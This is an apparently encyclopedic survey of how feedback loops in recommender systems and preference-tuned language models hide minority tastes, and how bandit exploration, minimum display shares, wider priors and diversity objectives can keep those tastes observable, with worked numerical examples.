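# Exploration and diversity constraints that keep minority preferences observable

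## How unusual preferences disappear from the data

Exploration and diversity constraints require a system that learns from people's choices to also show them options other than those it currently rates highest. They apply to recommender systems, which pick films, songs or products for each user, and to language models tuned on people's judgments of their text. Both kinds of system estimate what people want from how they react, but people can react only to what they see. If a system mostly shows what most people like, an unusual taste produces no clicks or ratings. The next version of the model is trained on those records, which don't show whether nobody has the taste or nobody had a chance to act on it.

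A recommender gives each item a score for each user, sorts the items by score and shows the top of the list. It then logs what the user clicks, plays or buys. Few people rate songs, so most of the training data comes from these logs, which contain nothing about songs that no one scrolled far enough to see.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is used to train language models, has the same limit. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a process in which people rank alternative responses, developers fit a reward model that turns the rankings into scores, and they then fine-tune the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The usual statistical model of the rankings is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person picks response A over response B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), where r is the score. The scores come only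 from comparisons, so if a person wanted a response that was neither A nor B, they pick the less bad one, and the reward model registers a preference for it.

Developers can work from a fixed set of comparisons or keep collecting new ones. With a fixed set, the information in the original data limits what the model can learn, as *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) points out. Collecting more helps, but the current model generates each new batch, so the batch mostly contains responses that model was already likely to produce. The paper's proof that this procedure converges fast also assumes feedback from a single exact source of preferences, an assumption that fails for a population with a minority in it.

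### Two kinds of minority preference

A minority preference can be one that few users hold. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) classifies users as majority or minority by whether the thing they like best is mainstream or niche. The term can also mean a lesser interest, one that makes up a small part of a single user's tastes. Someone who plays dance music all week and wants choral works on Sunday morning has a lesser interest in choral music, but may well count as a majority user because dance music is their favorite.

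Rare preferences and a user's lesser interests disappear for different reasons. When few users hold a preference, the system has little data on people like them and relies on the average of everybody else. But even with years of data on someone who mostly listens to dance music, the system may fill every slot with it and leave out their lesser interests. More data on that user will not change this, because the system chooses each slot separately and dance music is the safer choice each time.

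In both cases, the quantity to watch is the display probability, the chance that the system shows a given option to a given user (statisticians call it the propensity). This differs from exposure. *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, 2021) defines exposure for an item across all users, so an item shown to two users out of 100 has an exposure of 2%. That item's display probability can still be zero for the people who would like it. A preference is observable when the system shows the options that would reveal it often enough for users' reactions to outweigh the system's initial assumptions.

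### The feedback loop, step by step

The cycle has four steps.

1. **Population prior.** The system starts with an estimate of the user's tastes that it takes from all users.
2. **Best guess.** It shows the option with the highest estimate.
3. **Logged reaction.** The user likes the option or does not, and the system records this for the option on display only.
4. **Retraining.** The next model takes the log as its training data, derives a new prior from it, and the cycle begins again.

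Between the first step and the last, the system corrects its estimate for the individual as reactions arrive. The simplest rule for doing so is

posterior mean = (prior successes + observed successes) / (prior weight + observations)

The posterior mean is the updated estimate, and the prior weight is the number of observations that the starting estimate, or prior, counts for. With few observations, the prior dominates and the individual's estimate stays close to the population's, an effect called shrinkage. This is sensible for a typical user with a short history, because the population average predicts better than three or four clicks do. But the errors consistently fall on users whose preferences are far from that average.

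Suppose every user likes the common option 40% of the time, and the system predicts this correctly. Its prior for a rare option is 20%, with the weight of 50 observations, but one user would like that option 60% of the time. If the system always shows the option with the highest estimate, it shows this user the common one. The user's reactions then update only the estimate for the common option, so the estimate for the rare option is still 20% after ten thousand interactions. The error isn't visible in the log, because the user is satisfied 40% of the time, as the system predicted.

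If the system now displays the rare option n times, the user likes it 0.6n times on average, and the estimate becomes (10 + 0.6n) / (50 + n). This exceeds 0.4 when 0.2n is greater than 10, which takes more than 50 displays. If 2% of displays go to the rare option, 50 displays take about 2,500 interactions. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, study a short-video platform that serves a typical user about 400 videos a day, so 2,500 interactions take under a week there. They would take about 48 years for someone who picks one film every weekend.

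The threshold is higher when the preference is weaker. It equals the prior weight times the gap between the common option's rate and the prior rate, divided by the gap between the user's true rate and the common option's rate. A user who likes the rare option 45% of the time, and so would gain only a little from it, needs 200 displays instead of 50. The threshold is a break-even point for the average user. Individual reactions vary by chance, so after 51 displays the estimate has passed 40% for only about half of the users whose true rate is 60%.

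### Early simulations

Researchers first studied the loop in simulation, where they can set each user's true tastes and compare them with the resulting behavior. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving at every step. Each user had a fixed true utility for every item, knew most of it in advance, and picked the item with the best combination of known utility and position in the list. They compared four ordinary recommenders with two baselines. The four recommenders used overall popularity, matching content, social connections, and matrix factorization, which compresses users and items into a few hidden dimensions. One baseline ordered items at random, and the other, an ideal recommender, ordered them by true utility.

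To measure homogenization, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the user the system represented as most similar and computed the Jaccard index of their histories, which is the number of items both had consumed divided by the number either had consumed. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so they subtracted the overlap that the same users showed under the ideal recommender. When the recommenders trained only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then fell back. When they retrained at every step, overlap exceeded the ideal under all of them except the random one, and it kept rising without any matching gain in utility. The users who lost the most utility relative to the ideal were generally those whose histories had moved closest to a neighbor's. Chaney and colleagues plausibly suggest that these may be people whose tastes the compressed representation captures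 badly, though the evidence is a correlation across simulated users.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started instead from real ratings in the MovieLens 1M dataset, which contains about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender on the current data, let each user accept a film from the resulting list, and added that film to the user's profile with an estimated rating. All three algorithms they tested recommended more popular films as the rounds went by. The arithmetic is a weighted average. If recommended items are more popular than the existing data by an amount θ, and users add K of them to D existing interactions, average popularity in the data rises by Kθ / (D + K), and the next round starts from the higher figure.

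Women were the minority in this study, making up 1,709 of the users and giving about a quarter of the ratings. Mansoury and colleagues described each profile by its shares of 18 genres and compared profiles by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ more. Men's and women's profiles converged. Women's profiles moved toward the initial average of the whole population, men's moved slightly away from it, and under every algorithm women ended further from their own starting point than men did. Mansoury and colleagues note that this drift is in the system's record of users' tastes, since the simulation does not model the tastes themselves. The drift is probably larger than it would be with real users, because simulated users accepted films according to rank alone and could not ignore a bad list.

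### Newer evidence on recommenders

Both simulations are small and old, and later work complicates them. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) reported from Amazon purchase data that the feedback loop makes each individual's purchases more varied while concentrating total demand on a few products. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) revised the finding about individuals. The study ran eight recommenders through 24 monthly rounds of retraining on Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening histories. It varied the adoption rate, which is the probability that a user takes an item from the recommended list instead of choosing alone. At the end of the runs, higher adoption mostly went with more varied individual consumption. But within each run, individual variety fell month after month,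 whichever recommender was in use. A platform that compared heavy and light users of its recommendations on a single date would therefore get the direction of change wrong.

The recommender may not cause all of that decline. The paper reports the decline at every adoption rate in the study, including zero, at which users ignore recommendations entirely. In its model of unaided choice, 40% of the items a user considers are globally popular and another 40% are the user's own past favorites, so habit alone narrows consumption.

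How much users' choices converged depended on the algorithm and the market. On Amazon, overlap between users' purchases more than doubled under three of the eight recommenders as adoption rose from zero to full. On Last.fm, overlap rose by at most 15%, and ItemKNN, a simple method that recommends items similar to a user's past choices, brought new listeners to niche artists.

Preferences also disappear from the data when the people who hold them stop using the system. In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) model a majority class and a niche class of users who come back more often after a good recommendation and less often after a bad one, while the recommender keeps adjusting to whoever is using it. They prove that when the majority's share exceeds a threshold, the system moves towards a state in which only the majority remains. The threshold depends on how well the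 system can tell the classes apart. In their baseline simulation it was 35%, so the niche class vanished even when the two classes were equal in size. They also examined about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. Close to half of the listeners with mostly niche tastes went 30 days without activity, compared with a quarter of those with mostly popular tastes. These logs cannot prove that poor recommendations drove people away, since niche listeners may differ in other ways. If they did, the loss is worse than the number of departures suggests. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) finds that data from very active niche users improve recommendations for niche users, and for everyone, more than data from less active ones.

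The best field evidence that platforms miss preferences for content they do not show comes from a 2022 campaign to get late-night viewers to go to bed. Luo and colleagues studied the campaign, in which a short-video platform published clips of celebrities telling viewers to sleep. For a random tenth of its users, the platform added a small bonus to these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m., until the first clip appeared in the user's feed. About 18% of the treated group received a clip, against 2% of the control group. The treated group's late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and was still 3.6% above the control group's level eight weeks later, long after the bonus had ended.

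Luo and colleagues explain this by what they call self-censoring feedback. The feed had shown some users too little celebrity content to draw many reactions, so the system had no evidence for showing more until an extra display provided some. This fits the findings that users who never opened the app at night showed no effect and that the mix of recommended videos stayed different for weeks. The explanation fits less well with results from the later weeks, when the share of celebrity entertainment in the feed rose by only 0.6% in relative terms while games rose by 3.9%. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the system promoting categories that fans of celebrity content also tend to watch. The experiment is strong evidence that a single display can redirect a feed for weeks, but weaker evidence about which hidden taste the display revealed. Serving a detected preference also isn't always good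 for users, who may be shown these videos at three in the morning when they would be better off sleeping.

### The loop in language models

Developers of chat systems routinely retrain them on fresh feedback. *CharacterFlywheel*, a 2026 report on one such system in production, describes adding each new batch of preference data to the training of its reward models. Who gives the feedback therefore matters a good deal. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned identical copies of a model on synthetic feedback, one from an audience of 90% Democrats and the other from 90% Republicans. On 160 politically divisive survey questions that were not in the training data, the two copies chose different answers between 12% and 41% of the time, depending on the model family. In a smaller experiment, with one run per condition,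 the researchers replaced the separate streams with feedback from the whole population, and the difference fell from 31.9% of questions to 3.8%.

Törnberg and colleagues present pooling as a way to stop models from drifting apart politically. But pooling is a problem for minority preferences, because a model that learns from one undivided pool cannot preserve the groups' disagreement. Labeling the training examples by group can restore some of that disagreement. When every example named the user's party, Mistral-7B gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on 19–24% of questions, though a smaller Qwen model did so on only 3–4%.

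Retraining a model on model output does not reliably strengthen its existing habits. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models a trait such as flattery, misanthropy or superstitious optimism and trained each generation on the output of the one before. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the traits mostly persisted or faded. When the models trained on free-form documents, a trait grew in 12 of 270 trials. Growth was reliable only under direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and only when the weights carried over from cycle to cycle and the newest model's output always counted as preferred. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. A minority preference can stay lost even without such growth, because a model that keeps its habits from one generation to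 the next will presumably keep its gaps as well.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study what happens when people learn from the model too. They define lock-in as a state in which one set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle. In their mathematical version, one language model and N − 1 people all estimate the same unknown quantity. The model gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the model's belief a weight λ₂. Each side treats the other as independent evidence, so a person's own opinion comes back as apparent confirmation and counts twice. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group is certain not to settle on the truth. With 100 people, this happens whenever both weights exceed 0.1.

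Qiu and colleagues' evidence from actual use is mixed. They analyzed WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations with GPT models, and measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were. For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three dates on which a new model version replaced an old one. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When they followed individual heavy users and controlled for other influences, all six measures showed a decline, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence and leave the cause of the drops open. The evidence also concerns what people write about, which is not the same as what they would choose if they saw more options. For language models, the parts of the loop are well documented, but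 its long-run effect on real users remains a hypothesis with some support.

### Where the four remedies act

With bandit exploration, the system sometimes displays an option it is unsure about instead of its best guess, which raises that option's display probability above zero. Calibrated recommendation also acts when the system chooses what to display, but it adjusts the whole list so that each of a user's known interests gets its share of the places. A diversity objective changes what the system optimizes, either when it assembles a list or when developers retrain a language model. Deliberately varied responses change what people see when they state a preference, before any reward model is trained on their answers. Statistical correction of the logs can support all of these methods by giving more weight to reactions to rarely displayed options, but it cannot help where the display probability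 was zero, because there are no reactions to reweight.

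## Bandit exploration: trying options the model is unsure about

Most research on exploration uses the multi-armed bandit, a model of repeated choice in which a system learns the value of an option only by trying it. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, because a gambler facing several machines must find out which pays best while losing money on the others. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) traces the problem to William R. Thompson's work on clinical trials, where the options are treatments.

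In each of T rounds, the system picks one of K options, called arms, and observes a reward between 0 and 1, such as a click. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) defines regret as

R(T) = μ* × T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

where μ(a) is the average reward of option a, a₁ to a_T are the options the system picked, and μ* is the average reward of the best option.

Before each choice, a contextual bandit also observes a context, such as the user's location or listening history. It learns a policy, a rule that assigns an option to every context. Regret is measured against the best such policy. In the common linear version, the expected reward is a weighted sum of features of the user and the option. Users with similar features share those weights, so one person's reactions change the predictions for others.

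### Three rules for choosing

The simplest rule, greedy choice, always picks the option with the highest estimate, as in the feedback loop described earlier. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, show that this rule can get stuck even on the worst option. Suppose three options succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the system starts with an estimate of 50% for each. If it tries the 70% option first and succeeds twice, it keeps picking that option.

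Epsilon-greedy stores two numbers for each of the K options, the number of times it has been shown and its average reward. With probability 1 − ε it shows the option with the highest average, and with probability ε it shows one of the K options at random. After the user reacts, it updates both numbers for the option it showed. It therefore shows the current favorite with probability 1 − ε + ε/K and each other option with probability ε/K (*Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems*, 2014).

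The upper confidence bound rule stores the same two numbers but leaves nothing to chance. It computes an index for each option and picks the highest:

index = average reward + √(2 ln T / n)

Here n is the number of times the system has shown the option. The square root is the confidence radius, a margin of error wide enough that it almost always contains the true rate. An option can score highest because people like it or because the system has rarely shown it, and its radius shrinks each time the system shows it.

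Thompson sampling stores a probability distribution over each option's true success rate. For likes and dislikes, this is a Beta distribution whose parameters, α and β, count the likes and dislikes, including those in the prior. Its mean, α / (α + β), is the posterior mean from the earlier formula, and the distribution narrows as the counts grow. In each round, the system draws one random value from every option's distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. A like then adds 1 to that option's α, and a dislike adds 1 to its β.

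Thompson sampling therefore displays each option with the probability, given the data so far, that it is the best one. Russo and colleagues give an example with three options. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. Thompson sampling displays them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Epsilon-greedy would divide its experiments equally between the second option, which has already done poorly over 1,000 tries, and the third, which has barely been tested.

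### One user with a rare taste

The user from the earlier example is now on a music service that can play either dance tracks or choral works, which this user likes 40% and 60% of the time, respectively. The population prior is again 40% for dance and 20% for choral, but each prior now has the weight of only 10 observations, so Thompson sampling starts from Beta(4, 6) for dance and Beta(2, 8) for choral. The usual upper confidence bound rule has no prior and starts by showing each option once. Here it counts the prior as ten displays of each option, so that all three rules start with the same information.

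The user's reactions are fixed in advance so that the runs are comparable. Successive dance tracks get no, yes, no, no, yes, and then the same again; choral works get yes, yes, no. ε is 0.1 and T is 1,000. Two of the rules involve chance, so the table shows one possible run. In the columns for those two rules, the percentage is the probability of showing choral music in that round. The middle column gives the indexes of dance and choral music.

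| Round | Epsilon-greedy | Upper confidence bound | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dance, no (5%) | dance, no (1.58 / 1.38) | dance, no (15%) |
| 2 | dance, yes (5%) | dance, yes (1.48 / 1.38) | choral, yes (18%) |
| 3 | dance, no (5%) | dance, no (1.49 / 1.38) | dance, yes (31%) |
| 4 | dance, no (5%) | dance, no (1.42 / 1.38) | choral, yes (22%) |
| 5 | dance, yes (5%) | choral, yes (1.35 / 1.38) | dance, no (33%) |
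| 6 | dance, no (5%) | choral, yes (1.35 / 1.39) | dance, no (39%) |
| 7 | dance, yes (5%) | choral, no (1.35 / 1.41) | choral, no (44%) |

Epsilon-greedy has a 70% chance of showing seven dance tracks in a row, which leaves the estimate for choral music at 20%. Choral music needs more than 10 displays on average to overtake dance, which takes roughly 200 rounds. The upper confidence bound rule switches to choral music in round 5, after four dance displays have shrunk the radius for dance from 1.18 to 0.99. (The indexes can exceed 1 because only their order matters.) Thompson sampling becomes more likely to show choral music after every choral success and every dance failure. Both of these rules end the seventh round with an estimate of 4/13, or 31%, for choral music, which is up from 20% but still well short of 60%.

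### How low regret can hide a minority

All three rules can have low regret. *Online Learning* (2018) gives a regret bound proportional to √(KT ln T) for the upper confidence bound rule, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the same bound for Thompson sampling. The average regret per round for both rules therefore shrinks towards zero. Epsilon-greedy's regret grows in proportion to T if ε is constant, but only in proportion to ln T if ε falls at the right pace.

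None of this guarantees much to someone with a rare taste. Suppose 2% of users are like the one above, and everyone else likes only 20% of choral works. Without contexts, regret is measured against the single option that is best across all users. That option is dance, so a system that never plays choral music has zero regret. Even compared with a policy tailored to each user, it loses only 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 likes per round, about 1% of the total.

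A user's lesser interests fare worse, because minimizing regret does not reward variety. *Fair Personalization* (2017) identifies this as a general feature of bandit algorithms, which end up putting all the display probability for each context on the option with the best expected reward, and so on a single category.

Good regret bounds also depend on showing apparently inferior options less and less often. Under the upper confidence bound rule, an option that is worse by a gap Δ can be chosen only while twice its confidence radius is at least Δ, except in the rare cases when an estimate falls outside its radius. This limits it to 8 ln T / Δ² displays in T rounds. With a gap of 0.2, that is about 2,760 displays in a million rounds and about 4,150 in a billion. A service that uses one such bandit for all its users will have almost stopped playing choral music by the time most of them arrive.

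A falling ε has the same effect. Suppose ε is 10/t in round t, capped at 1, and the rare option needs more than 50 displays, as in the earlier example of shrinkage. With two options, half of the random picks go to the rare one, so reaching that many displays takes about 85,000 rounds. With ε constant at 0.1, it takes about 1,000. A typical user, who likes only 20% of choral works, loses about 10 likes in those 1,000 rounds. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* cites an earlier experiment that found no practical advantage in letting ε fall, so the better theoretical bound may matter little in practice.

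The weight of the prior matters even more. The next table repeats the two-option example and changes only that weight.

| Weight of each prior | First choral display, upper confidence bound | Choral display probability in round 1, Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 observations | round 5 | 15% |
| 50 observations | after about 80 dance tracks | 1.3% |
| 500 observations | never in 1,000 rounds | less than one in a billion |

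Both rules explore in response to uncertainty, and a prior built from many users leaves little uncertainty. When the prior is wrong about a user, the rules are therefore unlikely to try the options that would expose the error. Epsilon-greedy, the crudest of the three, has an advantage here because it explores 5% of the time regardless of the prior.

In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) calculate how large the loss can be with two options and two possible descriptions of the rewards, one of them true. When the true description has a small prior probability p, worst-case regret grows in proportion to √(T/p), and they prove that no better bound is possible for Thompson sampling. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.01 multiplies this bound by about seven. In their hard case, the safe option has the same reward under both descriptions, so the system can learn which is true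 only from the other option, which it rarely picks.

*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) contains a more extreme case. Safe options succeed half the time, and risky ones may succeed three-quarters of the time. If the prior gives each risky option only a 1/T² chance of being that good, Thompson sampling tries one within T rounds with probability on the order of 1/T. The loss per round therefore doesn't shrink as T grows.

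*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) limits the expected reward, averaged across the population, that Thompson sampling loses through a wrong prior to roughly H²ε. H is the number of rounds, and ε here is the distance between the wrong prior and the right one. Because the bound is an average, a prior can describe the population perfectly, with ε equal to zero, and still be badly wrong about one member. Liu and Li also distinguish average regret over the prior from regret for one true case.

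Pooling data does not always reduce exploration for a minority. In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) studied a linear contextual version of the upper confidence bound rule that serves a majority and a minority together. In one example, the minority's regret grows in proportion to √T when the majority is present and stays constant when it is absent. In a slight variation, the reverse happens. They proved that no algorithm can always match the better of the two outcomes.

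*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) explains the mechanism with three groups of travelers. The majority can use only one route, part of the minority can use only the other, and the rest of the minority can use both. The majority's trips remove the uncertainty about its route, so the system sends those who can use both to the less familiar one. Whether they gain depends on which route is better. The harm is small in the long run, and Raghavan and colleagues show that it nearly vanishes when contexts vary enough, even when the system chooses greedily. But these results assume that a route is equally good for everyone with the same features, so they don't cover users whose tastes differ in ways the features don't capture.

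### Minimum display probabilities and reserved slots

The most direct remedy is to stop display probabilities from falling to zero. Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization*, set limits for each category of content. For every category i, every user context and every round, they require

ℓᵢ ≤ total display probability of category i ≤ uᵢ

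Their motivating case is a news feed that learns a reader's politics and then shows only one side. If neither party's articles may exceed 75% of the feed, a Republican reader still gets at least 25% from the Democratic-leaning side. The feed can still personalize by giving the two kinds of reader opposite mixes and choosing different articles for each within a category.

Their faster algorithm is a version of epsilon-greedy. It stores the average reward of each article and then, in each round:

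1. It finds the permitted set of display probabilities with the highest expected reward. When the categories do not overlap, it can do this by giving each category its minimum and then filling the best ones up to their limits.
2. It mixes in a small, falling share of a fallback distribution that also respects the limits and gives every article some chance.
3. It draws an article from the mixture, observes the reaction and updates that article's average.

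The random share falls over time, but the category minimum remains.

Celis and colleagues prove that regret, measured against the best policy that obeys the same limits, grows only in proportion to ln T. The bound is ln T / (ηγ²), up to a constant. Here γ is the gap in reward between the best and second-best extreme allocations that the limits permit, and η measures how far the fallback distribution stays from breaking a limit. Tighter limits reduce η, which raises the bound.

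Regret measured against the best policy without limits grows in proportion to T and can be arbitrarily large. If a category's average reward is Δ below the best category's, giving it a minimum share of ℓ reduces expected reward by ℓΔ in every round, however long the system runs. For a typical user of the music service, a 5% minimum for choral music means 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 fewer likes per round. The same minimum lets the system detect the preference of the 2% of users who prefer choral music.

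The measured losses match this arithmetic. In a simulation with two categories, where articles from the less-liked one earned 0.1 less reward, reward fell by about a tenth of the minimum, or 0.025 for a minimum of 25%. Meeting the same limits by adding random picks to an ordinary bandit reduced reward considerably more, because random picks include a category's weakest articles.

A second experiment used reading records from 21 people, with news in seven categories. Under the tightest limits, the algorithms did hardly better than random picks within those limits. But Celis and colleagues had made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that readers get no reward from categories they had never read. This treats unfamiliarity as dislike, so the experiment could measure the reward lost by showing unfamiliar categories but not the benefit of discovering that someone likes one.

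The same experiment shows that, for a given difference between readers' feeds, maximums usually reduce reward less than minimums do, because they let the system avoid categories with no expected reward for longer. This makes maximums worse for detecting rare tastes. For example, a maximum on dance music moves plays to the runner-up, which is probably another popular genre. If seven categories have the same maximum, every category has to appear only if that maximum is below one-sixth.

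Minimums protect only tastes that have their own category. If choral music falls under "classical", a 5% share for classical can go entirely to popular piano pieces. Someone also has to choose the limits. *Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization* (2018) describes a prototype that lets users set them and shows the constrained feed next to an ordinary one for comparison.

A reserved slot is a simpler design. The platform sets aside, say, one place in a list of 20 for an option whose appeal is uncertain, and the normal ranking fills the rest. This gives such options the same 5% of places as a minimum display probability would, but it guarantees one in every list and confines any loss to that place. The slot has to be somewhere people look. At the bottom of a long page, it adds displays but draws few reactions, and a system that treats a lack of reaction as dislike will become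 less accurate.

### What to explore, and for whom

A minimum share for exploration doesn't determine which options to show. Picking uniformly at random works for a handful of genres but not for a large catalog of tracks. With 10,000 tracks and ε at 0.1, each track other than the current best has a 0.001% chance of being shown in a given round, or once per 100,000 rounds on average. Picking one of 20 genres at random and then showing its most promising track gives each genre at least a 0.5% chance, or once per 200 rounds on average.

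Exploring near a user's known tastes is even more efficient for finding interests that resemble old ones. Linear contextual bandits do some of this automatically, because a reaction to one choral work changes the estimates for every work with similar features. But this approach will be slow to offer choral music to someone whose history contains nothing like it, such as the dance listener. A reasonable compromise would be to do some of the exploration near known tastes and spread the rest evenly across categories.

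The remaining remedies change how uncertain the system is. One is to use a wider prior, which counts for fewer observations. Cutting the prior's weight from 50 to 10 raises the probability that the system shows choral music in the first round from 1.3% to 15% (see the table of prior weights). The drawback is that the system also explores more for typical users, for whom the narrow prior was right.

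Another option is to compute uncertainty separately for each user. In the upper confidence bound formula, n would then count only the times an item was shown to that user, so a million displays to other people would no longer shrink the radius. The user's average can still start from the population's estimate. Each new user then gets some exploration, but the system has to repeat it for every one of them. Neural linear bandits, which calculate uncertainty from features a neural network has learned, allow less drastic versions of this.

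### Choosing which responses to show a new user

The same question arises when language models adapt to individuals. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists personalization among many uses of bandits in these systems, along with choosing prompts and tools. The feedback is usually a choice between two responses, which makes the problem a dueling bandit. In each round, the system picks a pair and learns only which response the user preferred.

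Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T-POP*, compute uncertainty for a single user and start from nothing. Their method leaves the language model itself unchanged and trains a small reward model on this user's choices. In each round, it builds two responses token by token, a token being a word or part of a word. For the first response, it picks the token with the highest value of

probability under the language model + ω × predicted reward

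where ω sets the strength of personalization. For the second, it adds a bonus for uncertainty, much like a confidence radius. The bonus is large when a token would make the second response differ from the first in a way that the user's earlier choices have not tested. The user picks one of the two, and the system retrains the reward model on all the choices so far.

In tests with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, scores rose sharply over the first 20 choices and peaked between 40 and 60. In an ablation, the bonus for uncertainty about the user raised the score by 0.13, while a standard way of adding randomness to token choice raised it by 0.06. Random variation often changes the text in ways that don't matter to the user.

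T-POP provides little evidence about minority preferences. GPT-4o simulated the users, who wanted creative, verbose, concise or uplifting responses, and none of these preferences is rare. The method also considers only the 40 tokens that the language model rates most likely at each step of either response. If a user would like a kind of writing that the model almost never starts, the chance of showing it stays close to zero, however large the exploration bonus is.

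Learning each user's preferences from scratch takes dozens of choices, so other methods use what they learned from earlier users. This can harm people with unusual preferences. Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026), in *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, give the example of one user who cares almost entirely about one objective, such as helpfulness, while the others care about harmlessness. When the system averages everyone's training updates, the other users' updates can outweigh this user's and move the shared model in the wrong direction for that user. Their solution, which is not a bandit method, groups users whose updates are compatible and shares only within each group.

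*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) tests borrowing and exploration together. Its system, CODuel, is a math tutor with six teaching styles, from rigorous proofs to guiding questions. Students arrive one at a time and ask 24 questions each. For every question, the system shows answers in two styles, and the student picks one. A language model played the students from written profiles. Two of the researchers also judged 204 of the comparisons, and they agreed with the model slightly more often (74% and 73%) than with each other (70%).

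CODuel chooses the pair with the lowest total expected regret, counting both the regret from showing that pair now and the regret over the rest of the session after learning from the student's choice. It can therefore show a less promising pair if the answer would help distinguish between types of student. Looking ahead made no significant difference compared with showing the two styles that seemed best. A likely reason is that the system must always show two different styles, so even this greedy choice provides some exploration.

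The prior that CODuel learns from other students' completed sessions had a much larger effect. This prior is a mixture of several patterns of preference. One component is deliberately wide to accommodate students unlike any before. After n sessions, this component has a weight of at least 20 / (20 + n), which is 17% after 100 students and 5% after 350. If a student's first choices fit none of the learned patterns, the wide component gains weight, and the estimates follow the student's own choices.

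Puech and colleagues scored each method from 0, for random pairs, to 100, for the best possible pair on every question. With eight new student profiles, CODuel scored 48, a version that learned each student separately scored 30, and two methods with priors centered on the population average scored 23. With 350 students who each combined traits from a common list, one of the methods with an average-based prior scored 37, ahead of the 27 for learning each student separately. A prior centered on the average helps when people differ moderately from that average, but hurts when they form distinct types.

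The width of the prior mattered more than its shape. A single broad distribution did as well as the mixture in development tests, while a single narrow type increased avoidable regret by 9% to 30% on the new students. This is the best evidence in these experiments for wider priors as a remedy.

CODuel also guards against harmful borrowing by using the shared prior only while it predicts the choices of students who have finished better than separate learning does. In a simulated population of students with nothing in common, borrowing without this check raised the same measure of regret by 13%. But the check is based on the average over past students. If borrowing helps most of them, CODuel keeps using the shared prior even for a student it hurts, whose only protection is then the wide component.

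CODuel's results for the eight profiles ranged from 29, for a student retaking the course, to 61, for a humanities graduate. The graduate's taste was easy to learn because guiding questions were the best style for 97% of this student's questions. CODuel beat the strongest rival method, which learns each student separately, on every profile, but only by 29 to 25 for the student retaking the course. Each profile made up about an eighth of the students, so none was as rare as the 2% who prefer choral music. The system also can't discover that a student wants a seventh style, because the catalog has only six.

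## What exploration costs, what it returns and who pays

Each exploratory display replaces something the user would probably have liked more. In the music example, a typical user loses 0.2 likes each time a choral work replaces a dance track. That service plays one track at a time, but on a page with several recommendations, people can ignore the ones they don't like, so the loss may be smaller.

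### How much exploration people tolerate

Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, tested exploration with over 600 people, who had to pick a film from a fictional streaming service. Participants could keep a shortlist while they browsed, and a panel showed five recommendations based on it. Across six conditions, the researchers filled zero to five of these slots with random films. A real system would choose which films to explore more carefully, but the researchers wanted to know the worst harm that exploration could do.

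Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, the researchers' own summary of the study, reports that one or two random films had no significant effect on how relevant, helpful or transparent people found the recommendations. When random films filled many of the slots, all three ratings fell significantly, and the researchers describe a fairly sharp threshold. People also clicked on and shortlisted far fewer of the recommendations, so adding more random films past that threshold can reduce the amount of data collected.

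Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. Suppose a user needs only one appealing film out of five, and that an ordinary recommendation appeals 40% of the time and a random film 20% of the time. The chance that at least one film appeals is 92% with no random films, 90% with one, 86% with two and 67% with five. The first replacement lowers the chance by less than three percentage points and the fifth by about eight. This explains why the first few random films have little effect, but not why there would be a sharp threshold. Perhaps people give up on a list once most of it looks random.

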